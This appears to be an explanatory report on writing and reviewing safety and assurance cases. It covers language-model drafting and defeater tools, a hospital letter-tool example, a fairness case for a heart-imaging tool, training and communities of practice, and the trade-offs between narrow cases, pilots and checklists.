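The models made errors that a human would have to catch. One case, for a medical pump, used the label G3 for two different goals. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the goal about giving too much of the drug as having no evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both goals as lacking evidence, although the second had plenty. Models also missed some unfinished branches and flagged problems with supporting documents that existed but that nobody had given them. When the four models scored the cases themselves, they agreed with one another about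 as often as expected by chance.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. No study appears to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2026. The lack of an agreed answer would also limit a new study, because a better model may raise subtler objections that are harder for one researcher to score.

### The case against handing over the writing

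Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on the use of language models for assurance cases. Only eight described a test of whether the method works. Four works tested models' knowledge of notation, and six tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one of those six, a model fully matched more than half of the human-written defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider.

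Graydon and Lehman doubt that such results apply to real projects. The examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating text it was trained on. Most were also small academic examples that left out much of what real certification requires. They conclude that nobody has shown that these methods work on full safety arguments in any field.

Graydon and Lehman also argue that most of the cost of an assurance case comes from gathering information and thinking about it, rather than writing it down, and that a language model can't remove the need for that work. Six of the 14 works gave lower costs as a motive, but Graydon and Lehman question how much anyone can save by "automating away some typing". If a model writes the draft, engineers have to supervise it, which is a different task from writing, and nobody knows how well they do it.

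In the hospital's fragment, an author who had to support the claim about the checking program would have looked in the pharmacists' report for caught omissions and found none. A supervisor reviewing the fragment sees a finished sentence, a real document and a figure of 100%. The supervisor can still find the fault, but has less reason to look for it and may have 80 more nodes to check.

Bloomfield similarly distinguishes two kinds of difficulty that people have with assurance cases. Working out the argument helps them understand the system, while other difficulties, such as searching through badly organised files, only get in the way. A tool that removes both kinds may produce a tidy document whose owners understand less about their system. This would be a serious loss in nuclear power, where Bloomfield says a safety case is a way to show understanding.

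Language models also produce false statements that sound right. Graydon and Lehman found one when they searched for safety cases for "PES", which in engineering usually means programmable electronic systems. Google's automatic summary expanded the abbreviation to personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. An engineer would notice that mistake immediately, but might not notice an equally wrong sentence about an unfamiliar component.

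### What supporters can answer

Viger responds by using models to raise doubts and leaving the conclusions to people. A defeater that a model invents wastes some of the engineers' time, but if the model invents a reason to believe the system is safe, somebody may get hurt. He also presents his method as an addition to the engineers' own search, and the practitioners in his trial found it most useful as a check after their own first attempt. Engineers who work in this order still do most of the thinking that the sceptics want to protect.

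False doubts can still do some harm. A serious objection can get lost in a list of 60 weak ones, and a long list can make a team feel that it has searched thoroughly. Bloomfield found the process somewhat addictive and warns that it can replace thinking.

Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools and has a commercial interest in this area, has answered the NASA review directly. It says language models can draft the documents for a safety case as long as developers restrict the models to verifiable sources. That restriction would prevent invented documents, but not the hospital's error, since the pharmacists' report was genuine and verifiable.

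Supporters could also say that people do poor work without help from machines, as the Nimrod safety case shows. Graydon and Lehman accept that people make mistakes, but say it doesn't follow that automation makes fewer. They also want researchers to compare language models with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters. Viger's trial makes it likely that a model is better than no help, but doesn't show that it is better than a checklist.

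### Which stages could get shorter?

None of these experiments measured the total time to finish an acceptable case with and without a language model, and Graydon and Lehman list the total cost of certification as an open question. The collider study gives a rough idea of how much writing work a drafting tool would have to reduce. If its three main authors spread their 87 workdays evenly, about 68 went into writing and the rest into studying documents.

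Suppose a language model halved that and saved 34 days, or 255 hours. Somebody would then have to check the 506 nodes it generated. This would take 84 hours at ten minutes per node, which leaves most of the saving, but 253 hours at half an hour per node, which leaves almost none. Ten minutes is plausible for a definition or a familiar step, but checking that a report really supports a claim can easily take more than half an hour.

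Searching for defeaters takes much less effort to try. Reading 171 proposals at five minutes each takes about two workdays. If the team adopted 32% of them, as in Viger's trial, it would add about 55 defeaters to the case and then have to answer them. The collider case had 105, so the list would grow by about half. A tool that finds good defeaters may therefore improve the case but add to the team's work.

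Updating is a promising area because much of the work is finding what a change affects. In *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues propose having a model read a description of the change and list the parts of the case that may need revision. Viger reports that the approach worked in early tests for narrow changes, such as replacing one pattern with another throughout a case or correcting typos. Ordinary software can already do some of that. Changes like the move from version 3 to version 4 are harder, because the new writing style undermines a validation report that never mentions style. If the model left that report off its list, the hospital could keep relying on it.

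The table gives rough estimates for the five stages, based on these experiments and the hospital example.

| Stage | What tools can do | Likely effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the system | Search and summarize documents | Some saving, though the author still has to understand them |
| Arguing | Draft claims, fill in patterns, propose defeaters | Faster first draft; the total may rise or fall once checking and new defeaters count |
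| Gathering evidence | Run tests and judge the results | Potentially the largest saving, if somebody has validated the program that judges them |
| Reviewing | Check structure, suggest first objections | Some saving on routine faults, little on the final judgement |
| Updating | Flag outdated evidence, list affected claims | Large for simple changes, unknown for subtle ones |

A controlled experiment could replace most of these guesses. Researchers could give several teams the same system and documents, and plant faults such as a validation report whose sample contains no omissions. Some teams would work unaided, others would use a checklist, and the rest would use a language model. The researchers would count every hour until an independent reviewer accepted the case, including the hours spent checking drafts, and then count the planted faults that remained. They should also question the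 teams about the system afterwards, without letting them consult the document, to find out whether the teams that wrote less also learned less.

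## Can training, shared practice and smaller cases lower the barrier?

When a language model drafts a case, somebody still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims. The first hospital may have nobody who can do this, and skilled people are hard to hire. It could train its own staff, learn from people who have done the work before, or write a smaller case.

### An online platform for beginners

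The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have built the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, a free online platform for people who are new to assurance cases. Its designers want people to use it for goals such as fairness and explainability as well as safety. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes its three parts: an editor, a curriculum and a community area.

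In the editor, the user writes a top claim, adds claims about particular properties of the system, and attaches evidence to them. A beginner can start from a minimal outline with a goal, its context and one claim. Colleagues can comment on a single element, for instance to question a piece of evidence, and the owner decides who can view or edit the case. In the community area, users can browse public cases and argument patterns, adapt them, and share their own.

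*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a description by the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York for the British government's website, acknowledges the method's main limitation. It says an ideal case involves many stakeholders and repeated discussion, which "may require significant time and organisational capacity", particularly for large or dispersed teams. It says teams can scale the method down, but it doesn't explain what a smaller team should leave out.

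### A first case for a heart-imaging tool

*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team new to assurance cases tried the method. The team develops CemrgApp, which researchers use to analyse heart scans. Doctors don't use it for diagnosis. The wider project had already decided that the case would be about fairness, so the team did not choose its own top-level goal.

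The team first limited the case to one part of CemrgApp, the Scar Quantification Tool, because assuring all of the app's many tools was too difficult for a first attempt. Scar tissue in the heart's upper left chamber plays a part in abnormal heart rhythms, and it looks brighter than healthy tissue on one kind of MRI scan. The tool uses a neural network to outline the chamber, builds a three-dimensional model of it, and colours the model to show the amount of scar in each region.

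The team then split fairness into four parts identified by earlier research: reducing bias, including different people, having an equitable impact and avoiding discrimination. These led to six claims.

| Claim about the tool | What the team had | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces unwanted differences between operators | A study that found consistent results between users, and for the same user on different occasions | A new check if added features change how people use it |
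| Its pictures help patients take part in decisions | Nothing | Surveys, focus groups or trials of different designs |
| Its interface is intuitive | A procedure that the team wrote with clinicians, and standard colours | Usability tests with typical users |
| It is open source and easy for clinicians to obtain | Public code and a licence that lets anyone use it | Nothing, in the team's view |
| It doesn't need expensive computing | Nothing | A suitable measure |
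| It doesn't discriminate between groups of patients, and works consistently for users with different training | Input data in which 42% of patients were women | Accuracy figures for other groups, such as older patients |

The finished diagram has 15 elements, three of which are evidence for the six claims. Burr and colleagues call the case "clearly incomplete". Even the fourth claim has less support than it appears to, because a licence shows that clinicians are allowed to run the software but not that they can install it without help.

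The claim about discrimination is the most important and the hardest to support. A fairly even mix of men and women in the input data doesn't show that the tool is equally accurate for both. Suppose it gets 5% of scans wrong. To measure that rate to within two percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, the team would need about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

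scans from each group. Four age bands for each sex would make eight groups and about 3,650 scans, and an expert would have to judge every result. Burr and colleagues report that such data can be expensive and that agreements to share it can cause difficulties. The developers also keep adjusting the neural network as clinics supply new scans, so they would have to repeat the test. A course on writing arguments would help them see this problem, but it would not provide the scans.

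The case's stated context is also that trained health professionals will use the tool to support diagnosis, but at the time only researchers used it. Evidence from research use would therefore need a further argument that it applies in a clinic.

The exercise was still useful. Burr and colleagues say that the structure helped the team reflect on fairness and gave it some skill in a method new to it. The team also left with a list of tests to run. People could easily have repeated for years that the pictures help patients take part in decisions, but writing this down as a claim made it obvious that nobody had checked it.

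Burr and colleagues were assessing their own method, and they did not record how many hours the case took, test the team's skills afterwards or report whether the team later collected the missing evidence. Experts in the method also guided the team, and a hospital using only the website would not have that help. The case study is decent evidence that beginners can produce a helpful first draft with guidance, but it doesn't show that they can produce a case that a regulator should accept.

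### What do professional communities supply?

A community of practice is a group of people with a common interest who work out a shared way of doing something. Burr and colleagues think such groups matter because written guidance is hard to apply without seeing how others use it. Suppose one of the hospital's pharmacists watches an experienced reviewer ask how many omissions a test sample contained. The pharmacist will probably remember to ask the same question next time, and may learn more from watching the reviewer than from reading a chapter on evidence.

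The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has the longest-established community of this kind covered here. SCSC explains that its Assurance Case Working Group exists because technical standards require people to justify a system's safety but give little guidance on how to build a case or judge whether it is good enough. The group also maintains the GSN standard. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation*, its maintainers include experienced users, academics and software toolmakers, and anyone may reuse their work under an open licence. A beginner who learns the notation can therefore read cases from many industries.

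The group's other main product is SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which is free. It covers five topics where the group saw poor practice or a lack of advice: avoiding bias, weighing risks against benefits, dividing a large case into modules, separating arguments about risk from arguments about confidence, and including counter-arguments. SCSC says the guidance is not a tutorial, so a complete beginner needs to start elsewhere.

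The guidance lists 25 contributors from 17 organisations, including BAE Systems, Adelard, Critical Systems Labs and NHS Digital. Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) also lists 25 people, and nine names appear on both lists. This overlap preserves experience, but it also suggests that much of the shared guidance depends on a small group. The working group is open to newcomers, who can help with its work or just ask for updates, according to SCSC's *Assurance Cases Working Group*.

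In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute planned to act as a hub for work on frontier AI safety cases. It intended to do its own research on safety case sketches, have people look for weaknesses in them, run discussion forums and advise developers. It had begun working with two frontier developers and several research groups, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and was also talking to system safety researchers. A hub could address the lack of contact between AI researchers and safety engineers better than either group could alone, but the 2024 plan doesn't show whether it did.

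There is little evidence on how many people use any of these resources. A snapshot of the Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* on GitHub, the code-sharing site, shows eight copies of the code and 29 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Those figures don't count people who use the online version, but they don't suggest a large community of developers. In an August 2025 talk, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of AI*, Burr mentioned two publicly funded projects using the method, one in health care and one in aviation. No published figures appear to show how many cases people have completed with the platform, or whether members of any of these communities write better cases than other people.

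### How long does training take?

In 2023, Burr and colleagues held workshops with regulators, researchers, and companies that build data-driven technology. Participants repeatedly mentioned a lack of skills. Those from the companies said that limited resources and motivation made it worse, because their organisations often gave ethics little attention until a specific risk or a threat to their reputation appeared. Organisations had found more resources for security and data privacy, where the law is strict. This suggests that demand for assurance cases may have to come before much of the training.

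In workshops organised by Burr and colleagues, researchers tried writing part of an assurance case for a diabetes tool. Several struggled to write claims about fairness rather than about good project management. A claim such as "The project has an accountable leader" may be true of a very unfair tool. The team organised the workshops to improve its platform, not as a formal study, and doesn't report how many people attended.

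Some training is available. The Alan Turing Institute's curriculum has one level for trainees and another for specialists, and its introductory modules explain the method, the platform and how to share a case. The AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to AI assurance* takes about an hour and covers assurance in general rather than how to write a case. Someone can learn what assurance is for in that time, but probably not how to spot a misleading test sample.

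No published study appears to have measured how long a newcomer must train to write or review a case well. The three engineers on the collider team had 25 years of experience among them, but their success doesn't show how much experience is necessary. A useful study would give beginners different amounts of training, ask them to review a case with known faults, and count the faults they find.

Whether training saves time overall also depends on how many cases each person goes on to write. If a course takes 20 workdays and saves 5 on each later case, an employee has to write four cases before the employer recovers the time. An employee at a frontier developer with frequent model releases might write four within a year, but one at a hospital might never write that many. The hospital would probably do better to teach one person the basics and hire an experienced reviewer for a few days.

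Employers also have to guess whether the method will last. RISCS (2024), a British research institute for cyber security, studied the pilot of a new approach to security assurance from the National Cyber Security Centre. It found that firms' expected returns depended on how widely and quickly others adopted the approach. Earlier schemes had not lasted long, which gave firms a reason to wait. If enough of them wait, the new scheme will fail too. A government can reduce this risk by committing to a method for several years, but it should do so only if the method is good.

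### Why are good examples scarce?

People learn to write assurance cases partly by reading them, but practitioners interviewed by Cheng and colleagues complained that newcomers have few real ones to read. Burr and colleagues mention several reasons not to publish cases: privacy, trade secrets and the risk that a published case could help somebody exploit the system. This last risk is serious for frontier AI, because a case that explains why a model's safeguards work may also reveal which attacks come closest to defeating them.

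Confidentiality can even prevent the organisations that build a system from learning from one another. Adler and Klaes describe an assurance case that a supplier, a manufacturer and an operator would write together, each covering its own part. The supplier could hide the details of its part and disclose only what it guarantees and under what conditions. But the others might know of a counter-argument that the supplier has missed, and they couldn't raise it without seeing the supplier's reasoning. Adler and Klaes regard this conflict between safety and intellectual property as fundamental.

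Published cases can be reused for research and teaching. *CoDefeater* (2024) used the claims and defeaters from the collider case to test whether language models could find doubts about a system. The fallacy study by Greenwell and colleagues also depended on public cases. A teacher could give students a claim from the collider case and compare their doubts with the published ones. Burr and colleagues add that outside criticism makes it harder for a company to select only favorable evidence, although this works only if somebody reads the case carefully.

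Authors who can't publish a whole case can still publish part of it. Besides the collider case, *CoDefeater* used a fragment of a larger case for small drones, about whether a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, and released that fragment with its defeaters. The AI Security Institute planned to have people with different expertise inspect sensitive work and to publish the parts and lessons that were safe to share. Readers can practise individual steps on fragments, but they can't learn from them how distant branches of a large case depend on one another. The collider team needed joint meetings to work that out.

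### Narrow claims, proportionate cases and pilots

A team can also reduce the amount of work. The hospital's options might look like this:

| Option | What the hospital would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow claim | Argue only about omitted allergy warnings | Assurance about every other danger |
| A case scaled to the risk | Do less testing and review for a tool that can do little harm | Protection if it has misjudged the risk |
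| A low-risk pilot | Practise on a tool that summarizes meeting notes | Assurance about the letter tool, for now |
| A checklist | Answer a fixed list of questions | An explicit argument that the answers add up to safety |

Narrowing the claim is the most predictable way to save work. Suppose the letter tool has five main dangers and each needs 10 days of writing and 13 days of reading letters. A case about allergies alone would take 23 days, and a case about all five would take 115, or fewer if the same letters could be used for several tests. The heart-imaging team made a similar choice when it picked one tool. A manager may later describe the letter tool as "assured" without mentioning that the case covers only allergies, so the top claim has to state that limit.

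Scaling a case to the risk is sensible in principle, and SCSC's working group wants cases to be proportionate. But its 2021 guidance listed a paper on proportionality as still in preparation, so it did not yet fully explain what small teams most need to know, which is how much work a given risk calls for. Someone also has to judge the risk before deciding how much work to do, and that takes some of the expertise the team hoped to do without.

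Burr and colleagues warn that organisations may neglect low-risk systems whose risks add up. If a hospital has ten tools, each with an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

A hospital that considers each tool separately might decide that none deserves much attention, so it should keep a simple list of all its tools and review their combined risk.

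A pilot lets people make their first mistakes where the harm is small, but good results from a few trials may not lead to wider use. In *Security Assurance Cases* (2011), CESG, then the British government's technical authority for information security, described a report it had commissioned from York on using assurance cases for security. Six years later, Hawkins, Alexander and Kelly reported some promising experiments in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases* (2017), but said that assurance cases were still not widely used in security.

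Adler and Klaes recommend creating spaces where companies can try assurance cases on AI systems and evaluate the results. They want public funding or similar support for this early work, because it is expensive and the organisations doing it may not profit. A pilot team that recorded its hours could also supply the missing figures on training and labour. Figures from a low-risk pilot could understate the effort needed for riskier systems, because such a pilot avoids much of the hardest work, such as the long test that a strict limit requires.

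### What a checklist saves and what it drops

Adler and Klaes accept that a checklist can be faster and cheaper, because it removes most of the work of constructing an argument. Engineers who follow a technical standard still produce test reports and other documents, and an auditor can check every one. But the people who wrote the standard did not record why those documents together show that the system is safe.

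This causes trouble when a new system differs from the ones they had in mind. Adler and Klaes give the example of ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, which does not deal adequately with functions that interpret complex surroundings. A camera system might work as its designers intended and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. The industry had to write a second standard to cover such limitations. An explicit argument would have given engineers a better chance of noticing the gap, because they would have had to state why a system without faults should be safe.

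The hospital could write a checklist with three questions. Did two pharmacists validate the checking program? Did the letter tool pass its test? Does the hospital have a record of the version on the wards? The hospital could truthfully answer yes to all three even if the pharmacists had validated the program on version 3 and the wards used version 4. A fourth question, whether the validation used the current version, would catch the fault, but the hospital could add it only after somebody had thought of the problem.

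Checklists therefore work well for reusing existing reasoning but poorly for discovering new dangers. The hospital could write a modest assurance case once, turn its main lessons into a checklist, and use the checklist for routine monthly updates. Staff should return to the full argument whenever an answer is "no" or "don't know", or when the tool starts doing something new, such as suggesting doses.
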